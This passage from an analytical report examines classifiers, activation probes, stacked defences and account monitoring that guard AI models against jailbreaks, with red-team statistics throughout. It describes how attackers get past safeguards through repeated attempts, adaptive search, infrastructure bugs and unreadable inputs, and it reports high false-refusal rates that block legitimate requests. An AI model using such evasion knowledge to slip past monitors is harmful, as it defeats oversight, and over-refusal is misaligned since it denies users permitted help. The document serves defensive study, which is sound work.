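w_t = exp(m_t / τ) / (sum of exp(m_s / τ) over all positions s)
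```

The setting τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest logits, and the researchers set it to 1. With only two positions, a harmless opening at −4 and a later one at +2, the opening gets about 0.25 per cent of the weight and the later position gets 99.75 per cent. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting means that a single confident false alarm greatly increases the loss, which is appropriate when one alarm can cut off an answer.

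On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's and the classifier's mistakes were less alike. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

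Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. The recorded exchanges are weak evidence for that, since nobody wrote them with this probe in mind. The later red teaming of the complete system is a better test.

For an exchange that the probe escalates, the final score combines both:

```
z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier
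```

If the probe gives +1 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.8, a probability of about 31 per cent. Whether that leads to a refusal depends on the threshold.

Anthropic ran this system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries.

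Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The first row of the table shows their reimplementation of the first version, which is the baseline for comparing computation. They count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

| System | Added computation (first version = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 red-team queries | Production queries refused |
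|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold cut in computation, is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of any system in the table (150 divided by 3.5 is about 43). The cut is about 29-fold relative to the first version and 8-fold relative to the earlier cascade. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, which is probably the more useful number for anyone deciding whether to deploy a similar system.

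Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop from the original 0.38. But in the table the first version refused only 0.073 per cent, so the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The figures come from different classifiers on different traffic. The 0.05 per cent also covers every query the system flagged, some of which may have been harmful, so it is not strictly a false positive rate.

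### What "no successful attack" meant

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts, for rewards of up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that no attack was a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that got all eight target questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

One attack qualified as a serious vulnerability, so it must have gotten the model to answer six or seven of the eight questions. Those answers might be quite useful to someone planning a weapon.

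It is also hard to estimate the true rate from a single discovery. If discoveries arrive at random, one in 198,000 queries gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000, which includes the rates in the other three rows of the table. Anthropic also changed the campaign for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward, and giving participants practice questions with the grading criteria. Most of those changes should have helped the attackers, which counts in the final system's favour. However, 1,736 hours is less than half the time the public spent on the 2025 demonstration, where the universal jailbreak appeared only near the end.

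Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a person without training who wants to make a weapon needs reliable answers to a long series of questions and cannot easily tell which answers are wrong. In their illustrative calculation, each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time with fully detailed help and 50 per cent with half the detail. They assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on 60 per cent of steps and half the detail on the rest, so the average success rate is 77 per cent per step. The chance of completing all 50 steps is then about 8 per cent (0.95^50) with an unguarded model and about 2 in a million (0.77^50) with the classifiers.

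The large difference comes from multiplying the chances of success at 50 independent steps. A real person whose experiment fails can ask again, try something else or consult a textbook. The researchers accept this and offer the calculation only as an illustration. It reasonably supports the claim that partly useful answers are worth much less than complete ones, but it cannot show how much safer the classifiers make the world.

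### Choosing the threshold

An operator who wants to choose a threshold on principle can compare expected costs. For each exchange,

```
expected cost = false positive rate × share harmless × cost of a wrong block
              + miss rate × share harmful × cost of a miss
```

The miss rate is 1 minus the detection rate. Take the invented classifier from the first section, which detected 95 per cent of harmful exchanges with a 2 per cent false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5, and 80 per cent with 0.1 per cent at 0.9. Suppose that 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and count costs in units of one wrong block. If a miss costs as much as 10,000 wrong blocks, the expected cost at 0.5 is

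```
0.02 × 0.9999 × 1  +  0.05 × 0.0001 × 10,000  =  0.069998
```

or 69,998 per million exchanges. The other results, also per million exchanges, are:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless exchanges blocked | 19,998 | 1,000 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 20 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 wrong blocks | 20,498 | 3,000 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10,000 wrong blocks | 69,998 | 201,000 |

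The lower threshold catches 15 more harmful exchanges but wrongly blocks 18,998 more harmless ones, about 1,270 for each extra catch. It is better only if missing one harmful exchange does more harm than wrongly blocking that many harmless ones. The higher threshold is clearly better for rude jokes, but for weapons that could kill thousands of people, most people would choose the lower threshold, and quite possibly an even lower one.

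The calculation is simple, but nobody knows how much harm helping with a biological weapon would do, or how many of the people asking are serious. Sharma and colleagues did not try to estimate either. They set limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of multi-turn conversations, and then searched for the pair of thresholds that detected the most jailbreaks within those limits. This sensibly avoids inventing a number for a catastrophe, but it still implies a judgement about how bad a missed jailbreak is, since a developer who feared misses more would have accepted looser limits.

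A developer can also reduce the harm from wrong blocks. When a classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model that Anthropic released in June 2026, the system passes the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. If this halves the harm from a wrong block, a miss needs to do only half as much harm to make the lower threshold in the example worthwhile.

### Average error and an attacker who searches

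The formula treats the miss rate as fixed, but a miss rate is an average over a particular set of harmful inputs. It applies to future inputs only if they resemble that set, and they may not, because attackers search for inputs that the classifier misses.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of a successful jailbreak even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, the figure from the automated tests, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.956^n, or about 89 per cent after 50 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and fifty failures with similar prompts suggest that the fifty-first is less likely to work. But a person can also learn from each failure, which a test on a random sample of prompts does not measure. Once a prompt works, its author can reuse or publish it. The classifier then misses that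 prompt every time, but its average on the old test set doesn't change.

The results from early 2025 are consistent with each other. The practical system stopped more than 95 per cent of synthetic jailbreaks, and determined members of the public found a universal jailbreak against a classifier-guarded Claude within a week.

Some prompt will almost certainly get through any system that accepts arbitrary text, so asking whether one exists isn't very informative. It is more useful to ask how long skilled people need to find one, how many forbidden questions it gets the system to answer, and how good the answers are. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one serious vulnerability in their final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the first discovery took in any of the other three systems. That figure reflects a particular group of people working for a particular reward, and a government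 weapons programme could put far more people and money into the search.

The public demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. It points out that in ordinary use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers, and retrain the classifiers when somebody found a weakness. These measures limit how much an attacker can search for weaknesses, provided that Anthropic can see the search and it isn't spread over many new accounts.

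People looking for jailbreaks also search for flaws outside the classifier. The bug that released 128 extra tokens was in the surrounding software, and Cunningham and colleagues again found that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks. Network defenders face the same problem, since even a firewall with a perfect rule set fails if an administrator forgets to route traffic through it.

### Gaps in coverage

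A classifier trained on a chemical-weapons constitution is not meant to block phishing. Each additional subject needs its own categories and examples, and someone has to decide what to block. Reading the whole exchange also does not help the classifier detect mosaic prompts, because their parts are in separate conversations.

The tests were also narrow, since people asked a chatbot a fixed set of questions. Sharma and colleagues leave open how well the classifiers work in other settings. For example, an agent that follows instructions hidden in an email might delete its user's files without writing anything about weapons.

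Running an activation probe requires access to the model's internals. Anthropic can run one on Claude, but a company that buys access to Claude to build a recruiting assistant cannot, so it has to rely on classifiers that score text. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the probe.

### Later classifiers on Claude Fable

Anthropic has since extended the approach to subjects in which harmless requests are much more common. Claude Fable 5 launched with safeguards that included classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That is not directly comparable with 0.05 per cent of queries, because a session can contain many queries. But false alarms matter more here, because people ask for help with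 debugging or blood tests far more often than they ask about nerve agents. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, for cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately enlarged what it calls the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway.

At first, the classifier blocked almost all biology requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users but accepted it because misuse could be catastrophic. Over several weeks that summer, its staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, used the new version to produce training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier sent biology requests to the weaker model about 85 per cent less often.

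This is the closest thing here to updating a signature, but it took weeks, whereas loading a list of file hashes takes minutes. The new classifier lets through most questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. It still blocks questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers gained little. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but does not report miss rates from before and after the change. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the 85 per cent came from better separating harmful requests from harmless ones, and how much from a decision to let more through.

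Fable 5.1 followed in September 2026. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, but reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. Its staff found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, again has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model for vetted users, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for it. The application lets Anthropic check who is asking, which a classifier cannot determine from the text of a prompt.

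## An experiment with seven safeguards in one stack

Defence in depth is the practice language model developers most often borrow from classical security. The usual argument for it is that if two layers each miss a tenth of attacks, only a hundredth will get past both. This is true only if the two layers' misses are unrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose likelihood filter failed against fluent text, tested that filter as one of seven safeguards around the same model. Most of the seven added very little security, and the full stack refused most of the harmless requests it received.

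### When two layers miss the same attack

Suppose that one layer misses a share p1 of attacks, another misses a share p2, and both see the same input. The share that both miss is

```
p1 × p2 + ρ × √( p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2) )
```

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same attacks. Two layers that each miss 10 per cent jointly miss 1 per cent if ρ is 0. If ρ is 0.5, they miss

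```
0.1 × 0.1  +  0.5 × √(0.09 × 0.09)  =  0.01 + 0.045  =  0.055
```

or 5.5 per cent. The extra layer still stops nearly half of what gets past the other one, but an operator who simply multiplied the miss rates would expect less than a fifth of the actual number of successful attacks.

The idea comes from engineers who build redundant systems, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied it to pairs of intrusion detectors. Even if two detectors work separately, they tend to miss the same attacks because some attacks are hard for both. In this invented example, half of all attacks are of type X and half of type Y, and each detector misses 10 per cent overall:

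| | Type X | Type Y | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A misses | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Detector B misses | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Detector C misses | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| A and B both miss | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| A and C both miss | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

Misses are independent within each type of attack, but A and B together still miss more than the 1 per cent of attacks that multiplication predicts, because both are weak against type Y. A and C together miss less than 1 per cent. They have what Littlewood and Strigini call "tailored diversity", in which each layer is especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. This diversity matters even more when attackers adapt, because an attacker who switches entirely to type Y doubles the success rate against A and B but gains nothing against A and C.

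Redundancy can help even when failures are correlated. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three that decided by majority vote were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some groups were less reliable than some single versions, so the average is little help to someone who has to vouch for one particular system.

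### Seven safeguards and two kinds of attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed worked mainly with Vicuna-7B and repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. They tested these safeguards:

- the likelihood filter, which blocks improbable text
- a token-anomaly statistic, which measures how odd a prompt looks on the surface without using a model
- two probes that read the protected model's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
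- a guard model, which is a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters that checks both prompt and answer
- a priming prompt, which adds standing instructions that encourage the model to refuse
- a perturbation aggregator, which gives the model four slightly garbled copies of the prompt and goes with the majority, whether that is to refuse or to answer

For each of 100 harmful requests, an attack program searched for a prompt that would get past a given safeguard, knowing how that safeguard worked. The researchers ran the search three times, which makes 300 attempts per safeguard. They then repeated everything with a different kind of attack that tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. They also gave each safeguard 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. The results for Vicuna were:

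| Safeguard | Attack success, main attack | Attack success, other attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

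Against the main attack, the guard model was the only safeguard that made a large difference. Someone who had run only that test would keep the guard and discard nearly everything else. But the guard let through 19 per cent of the other attack's attempts, because that attack produced requests that the guard classified as harmless. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite the 81 per cent that failed as evidence that the guard was not useless, but this is weak evidence because 78 per cent failed with no safeguard at all.

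The priming prompt, by contrast, did nothing against the main attack but cut the other attack's success rate from 22 to 7 per cent. On these figures, the guard model and the priming prompt are the safeguards in the stack most like detectors A and C, although both refuse many harmless prompts.

### Do the layers fail together?

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

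- If an attacker works on each safeguard separately, do the same harmful requests succeed?
- If two safeguards see the same prompt, do they both miss it?
- How many attacks succeed against the assembled stack?

The formula applies to two safeguards that see the same prompt. Attacking each safeguard separately does not give its ρ, because one safeguard might catch a prompt written to get past another.

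When the researchers attacked the safeguards separately, the correlations for pairs without the guard model ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Repeated runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.620. At a success rate of 74 per cent, about 67 of the 100 requests would then succeed in both of two runs, compared with 55 if the runs were unrelated. None of the safeguard pairs was distinguishable from that level. The highest was only 0.026 above it, while the three comparisons behind the 0.620 average ranged from 0.564 to 0.658.

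Most of the apparent overlap between the safeguards arises because some harmful answers are easier to get out of Vicuna than others, as with the two types of attack in the example above. Adjusting for this difficulty reduced the average correlation by 71 per cent. Pairs that included the guard model had correlations near zero, but only because the guard blocked almost everything and left few successes to compare.

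The researchers then gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30 and the token-anomaly statistic 7. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none at the chosen thresholds. Their results were therefore identical and had a correlation of 1, which is not evidence that they share a subtle blind spot.

The assembled stack is what an operator would actually deploy. With all seven safeguards, 2 per cent of attacks succeeded, against 3 per cent for the guard model alone, and there were too few successes to tell whether the other six had helped. The researchers therefore also attacked the stack without the guard:

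| Estimate for the six safeguards without the guard | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Multiplying their separate success rates | 14% |
| Counting requests that got past every safeguard separately | 47% |
| Attacking the assembled stack | 57% |
| Best single safeguard | 65% |

Multiplying the separate success rates gives a badly wrong estimate, mainly because each rate already reflects Vicuna's own refusals, so multiplying six of them counts those refusals six times. Counting the requests that got past every safeguard separately gives a better estimate, but it is still too optimistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers. Chance probably explains some of it too, since a request that fails in one run often succeeds in the next. Even with no safeguard, two runs with 74 successes each have only about 67 in common.

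Six layers therefore reduced attack success by about 7 percentage points more than the best of them did alone. The researchers also tested four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

Layers around one model could plausibly fail together because they depend on that model. The likelihood filter uses the protected model's token probabilities, the probes read its activations, and the aggregator depends on its answers. A prompt that moves the model out of its usual refusing behaviour could mislead all of them at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected to find this, but their measurements can be explained without it, since differences in difficulty explain most of the correlation. Testing the idea properly would require changing the underlying model while keeping the safeguards the same.

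### How false refusals accumulate

An attack has to get past every layer, but a harmless request fails if any one layer blocks it. If the layers make independent mistakes at rates f1, f2 and so on, the share of harmless requests that the stack refuses is

```
1 − (1 − f1) × (1 − f2) × ... × (1 − fn)
```

Seven layers that each wrongly refuse 1 per cent would together wrongly refuse 6.8 per cent. With the rates in the table above, the formula gives a combined rate of 81 per cent.

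The safeguards' false refusals overlapped, however. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 60 per cent of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one safeguard acting on its own. Overlap is welcome in false refusals, although it is a weakness in catching attacks. A layer that is usefully different from the others may also refuse harmless requests that they would allow.

The full stack refused 83 per cent of harmless prompts, including 23 of the 100 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some layers change what the others receive, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. For example, the priming prompt alters the model's instructions, and the aggregator then garbles the prompt that accompanies them. The guard model alone had a false refusal rate of 26 per cent, so the other layers added 57 percentage points with no measurable gain in security. Without the guard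 model, the stack refused 82 per cent of harmless prompts, and 57 per cent of attacks succeeded.

These prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The stack refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, which came from a benchmark designed to expose excessive refusals.

### How far the results reach

Both models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The experiment used only 100 harmful requests, each in a single message. With so few requests, its estimates of correlation are rough, and their 95 per cent intervals are typically about 0.34 wide. A moderate difference in correlation between two pairs of safeguards could easily go unnoticed.

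The method also works worst where the defence is strongest. On Llama-2, the full stack stopped all 300 attempts, so there were no failures to correlate. The stack also refused all 100 harmless prompts, half of which the model refused on its own. The results therefore do not establish that the layers around a leading commercial model overlap. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's probe and separate classifier made usefully different mistakes.

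Luo and Han (2026) got more encouraging results for layers in a broader comparison, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, which covered 19 attacks and 15 defences. They found no single best defence, but well-chosen combinations from different stages, such as a check on the input and another on the output, gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness. Unlike Alotaibi and Ahmed, they discarded combinations that made the model much less useful before testing the rest against attacks. Their attackers also knew less about the defences. Both differences probably help explain the better result, and measuring usefulness first seems a sensible way to choose layers.

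### A gate that let requests skip the defence

The order of the layers matters too. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) first built a defence with a risk gate. A classifier scored each prompt, and only flagged prompts went through the protective rewriting that made up the rest of the defence, so harmless requests avoided its side effects.

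Of 300 harmful requests, the gate cleared 116 as safe and passed them to the model with no defence. Those 116 accounted for 73 per cent of the successful attacks. Later layers could not catch them because requests that the gate clears never reach those layers. Two independent classifiers that each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests together miss only 1 per cent if both check every request and either can block it. If the second checks only what the first flags, they miss 19 per cent, because the first clears 10 per cent and the second misses another 9 per cent. Anthropic's cascade has the same structure, so its first stage needs a low threshold for flagging requests.

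Bayoumi and colleagues removed the gate. Their final design adds protective instructions to every prompt, and the model then checks its own answer in a fresh context and withholds any answer it classifies as harmful. On a fixed set of attack prompts, the attack success rate fell from 26.3 per cent with the gated design to 9.7 per cent with the final one on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 14.7 to 4 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. Some of that improvement comes from the new answer check rather than from removing the gate.

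False refusals rose because harmless requests now went through the whole defence as well. On 250 safe prompts written to look harmful, the final design refused 19.6 per cent on Qwen and 25.6 per cent on Llama, compared with 9.6 and 8 per cent with no defence. Bayoumi and colleagues give no false refusal rate for the gated design, so it is unclear how much of the rise of 10 to 18 percentage points comes from removing the gate.

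### What makes layers differ

The final design's output check contributed more than its extra input layer. On Qwen, 20.3 per cent of the fixed attacks succeeded against one of the input defences alone. Adding a second input defence lowered this only to 18.3 per cent, and then adding the output check lowered it to 9.7 per cent. Both input defences rely on the model continuing to obey an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text. The output check reads the answer without that text, so it can still work when the instruction has failed. It also caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. However, it depends on the model's ability to recognise harm in its own answers, which Bayoumi and colleagues suggest measuring separately for every model.

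A layer must also be able to read the attack. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted how many of a guarded system's refusals came from the guard and how many from the model behind it. In one comparison, two systems looked almost equally safe, refusing 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests. The first system's guard had blocked 99 of them. The second system's guard had blocked none because it could not read that kind of input, so all 91 refusals came from the model. With a more compliant model, guards with this gap left attack success at about 60 per cent, the same as with no guard, while the guard that could read the input cut it to 2 per cent.

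Layers that work by different mechanisms can come close to the ideal of independent misses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, collected 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, and checked which ones several AI judges and a set of 174 text-matching rules would stop:

| Pair of layers | Missed separately | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
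| Two Claude models as judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges have a ρ of about 0.43, close to the worked example at the start of this section. Using judges from different companies did not make them independent. Better rules did not necessarily improve the stack either. Yang added rules that cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through.

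This test used a fixed set of actions, but an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that no rule matched. Even without such an attacker, the rules missed 53 per cent of dangerous actions in a collection about cloud systems and other subjects the rules did not cover. A deterministic control such as a permission is harder to evade because it does not depend on wording.

Account limits restrict how often someone can try an attack. When an attacker had ten attempts per request, success against Bayoumi and colleagues' final design rose from 9.7 to 45 per cent on Qwen. Most of the rise came from the extra attempts. In a sample of 100 requests, the attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the model's replies, and on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. Stopping an account after a few suspicious attempts would therefore probably help more than making refusals less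 informative. Bayoumi and colleagues did not test account limits, and an attacker with many accounts may be able to get around them.

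## OpenAI's automated monitors and human reviewers

OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to identify suspicious accounts. Automated monitors block dangerous answers while the user waits, and OpenAI uses a slower process to decide what to do about the account.

### The 2025 design

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and operates software for its user. It was the first release that the company treated as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning that it might help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI described the safeguards in the product's system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, tests and protections. Suppose that a user asks the agent why a virus experiment keeps failing:

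1. The model's training is the first safeguard. OpenAI trained it to refuse all help with weapons and to give no detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, which are useful to both legitimate researchers and attackers.
2. A fast topic classifier checks whether the conversation is about biology. This one is, so it goes on to the next stage. A question about tax would not.
3. A reasoning monitor, a slower language model that works through a problem before giving a verdict, assigns the agent's answer to a category. The main ones are weaponisation, high-risk dual use and low-risk dual use.
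4. The system blocks the answer if its category is unsafe to show. General explanations of virology count as low-risk, so the user still gets those.
5. Automated systems and human experts on biological threats also look for users who are trying to create such a threat. OpenAI bans the ones it finds, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts and, in extreme cases, may notify the police.

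The monitors covered all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages and the agent's calls to outside tools. The two stages resemble Anthropic's cascade, but OpenAI's first stage has a simpler task because it only has to detect biology, not judge whether it is harmful. The slower second monitor can then skip most conversations, but it can't catch anything harmful in the ones the first stage clears.

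OpenAI published these results for the two monitors:

| Monitor | Test material | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Conversations resembling real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult biology examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the category the monitor is meant to detect. For every 1,000 harmful examples in the difficult test, the reasoning monitor caught 838 and raised about 457 false alerts. That test included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so the monitor probably detects a larger share of ordinary harmful requests. But its precision on ordinary traffic could be much lower, because harmful requests are much rarer there. OpenAI chose to favour detection over precision and warned that the monitors would sometimes block safe uses.

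The model alone responded safely to 87.9 per cent of a set of difficult prompts written by red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, which left 12.1 per cent for the monitors to catch. If the reasoning monitor missed 16.2 per cent of those, as it did in its own test, about 2 per cent of the prompts would get an unsafe answer past both safeguards. The real figure may well be higher, because the model and the monitor may miss some of the same prompts.

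FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent's safeguards before release and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which let an attacker past some of the layers of protection. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that the product relied heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure.

OpenAI used the same monitors when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It did not test them again and reprinted the old figures in GPT-5's system card. Reusing the figures is reasonable for the topic classifier, since biology looks much the same whichever model is discussing it, but less convincing for the reasoning monitor, which now had to assess a different model's answers.

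OpenAI also offered GPT-5 through its API, the interface that other companies use to build products on a model, and this raised a new problem. One API account can serve thousands of people, so banning it for one person's behaviour would cut off all of them. OpenAI therefore introduced a "safety identifier", a field in which a developer can mark which end user sent each request. OpenAI can then have its monitor check answers to a flagged user before sending them, or reject that user's requests without affecting the account's other users.

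### The safeguards around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI still used this basic design for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitors that cover hacking as well as biology and chemistry.

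Astra's own refusals have improved. In tests without the monitors, it responded safely to 99.8 per cent of the most severe biology requests, compared with 94.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 2.2 per cent of harmless biology requests, twice as many as before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI's attack programs had written the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models.

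OpenAI trains these refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. The aim is sensible, but separate training does not guarantee it.

The first stage now combines classifiers that read the text with classifiers that read the model's activations, and a flag from any of them sends the exchange to the reasoning monitor. For higher-risk uses, an activation classifier can also pause an answer partway through. A separate check then decides whether the text is harmful, and the answer either resumes or stops for good. A false alarm at this point briefly delays the answer, which is much better for the user than losing it.

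When OpenAI assesses an account as higher-risk, it also makes Astra's refusals stricter, so that the model refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests it would normally answer. The monitors use more context for such accounts too. Treating these accounts differently makes statistical sense, because a given classifier score is stronger evidence of an attack when the account already looks suspicious.

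SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. According to OpenAI, it refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the requests it did not refuse may be ones that OpenAI's policy permits and SecureBio's does not. Astra also refused more harmless requests, 4.7 per cent compared with 1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

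A count of blocked requests is harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models, and acknowledged that they could hinder harmless users. The increase could have come from better detection, a stricter policy or more false alarms, and probably came from all three.

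OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to most external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a defence in depth that runs from research to release and includes protection against misuse by outside users.

### Why most alerts can be false

The more exchanges a company monitors, the more its false positive rate matters. Stefan Axelsson explained why in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks. In Axelsson's example, a computer system produces a million audit records a day, and 20 of them belong to intrusions. Even if a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 harmless records, about a third of its alarms will be false.

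The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, the share of alerts that are real is

```
precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))
```

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them malicious. Its classifier detects 99 per cent of the malicious exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of the harmless ones, a rate equal to the refusal rate Cunningham and colleagues reported for Anthropic's final system. Each day the classifier raises 99 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so about 2 per cent of its alerts are real.

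Now add a second stage that looks at the flagged exchanges more carefully and keeps 95 per cent of the true alerts and 2 per cent of the false ones. Suppose also that a person needs ten minutes to review an alert and can spend six hours a day reviewing:

| | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts per day | 99 | 94 |
| False alerts per day | 5,000 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 2% | 48% |
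| Review time per day | 850 hours | 32 hours |
| Reviewers on duty | 142 | 6 |

The second stage misses five more malicious exchanges but reduces the number of reviewers from 142 to 6. Perfect detection in the first stage would add only one true alert a day, while halving the false positive rate would remove 2,500 false alerts. Axelsson likewise concluded that an intrusion detector's performance depends mainly on its ability to suppress false alarms.

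The example assumes that a person reviews every alert, but OpenAI's monitors can block an answer without waiting for human review. Accounts go to further review once they reach certain risk thresholds, according to the Astra system card. Requiring several alerts from one account can greatly reduce the workload. Suppose the invented service has 500,000 users who make 20 exchanges each per day, and false alerts fall on them at random. An innocent user then has about a 1 in 7 million chance of three false alerts in a day. A rule that sent accounts to review after three alerts in a day would flag about one innocent user every two weeks.

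In practice, false alerts cluster around certain users. A virologist or a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems) may set off the same classifier every working day, while an attacker who needs only one or two answers stays below the limit for review. Reviewers are therefore likely to see many accounts belonging to people whose legitimate work looks dangerous, and they have to distinguish these people from attackers.

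### What the reviewers decide

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest description of this work, although it is mostly about violence, not biology or hacking. OpenAI finds potentially concerning activity with classifiers and reasoning models, as well as blocklists and hash matching, the old signature method. Trained staff then assess flagged accounts and conversations.

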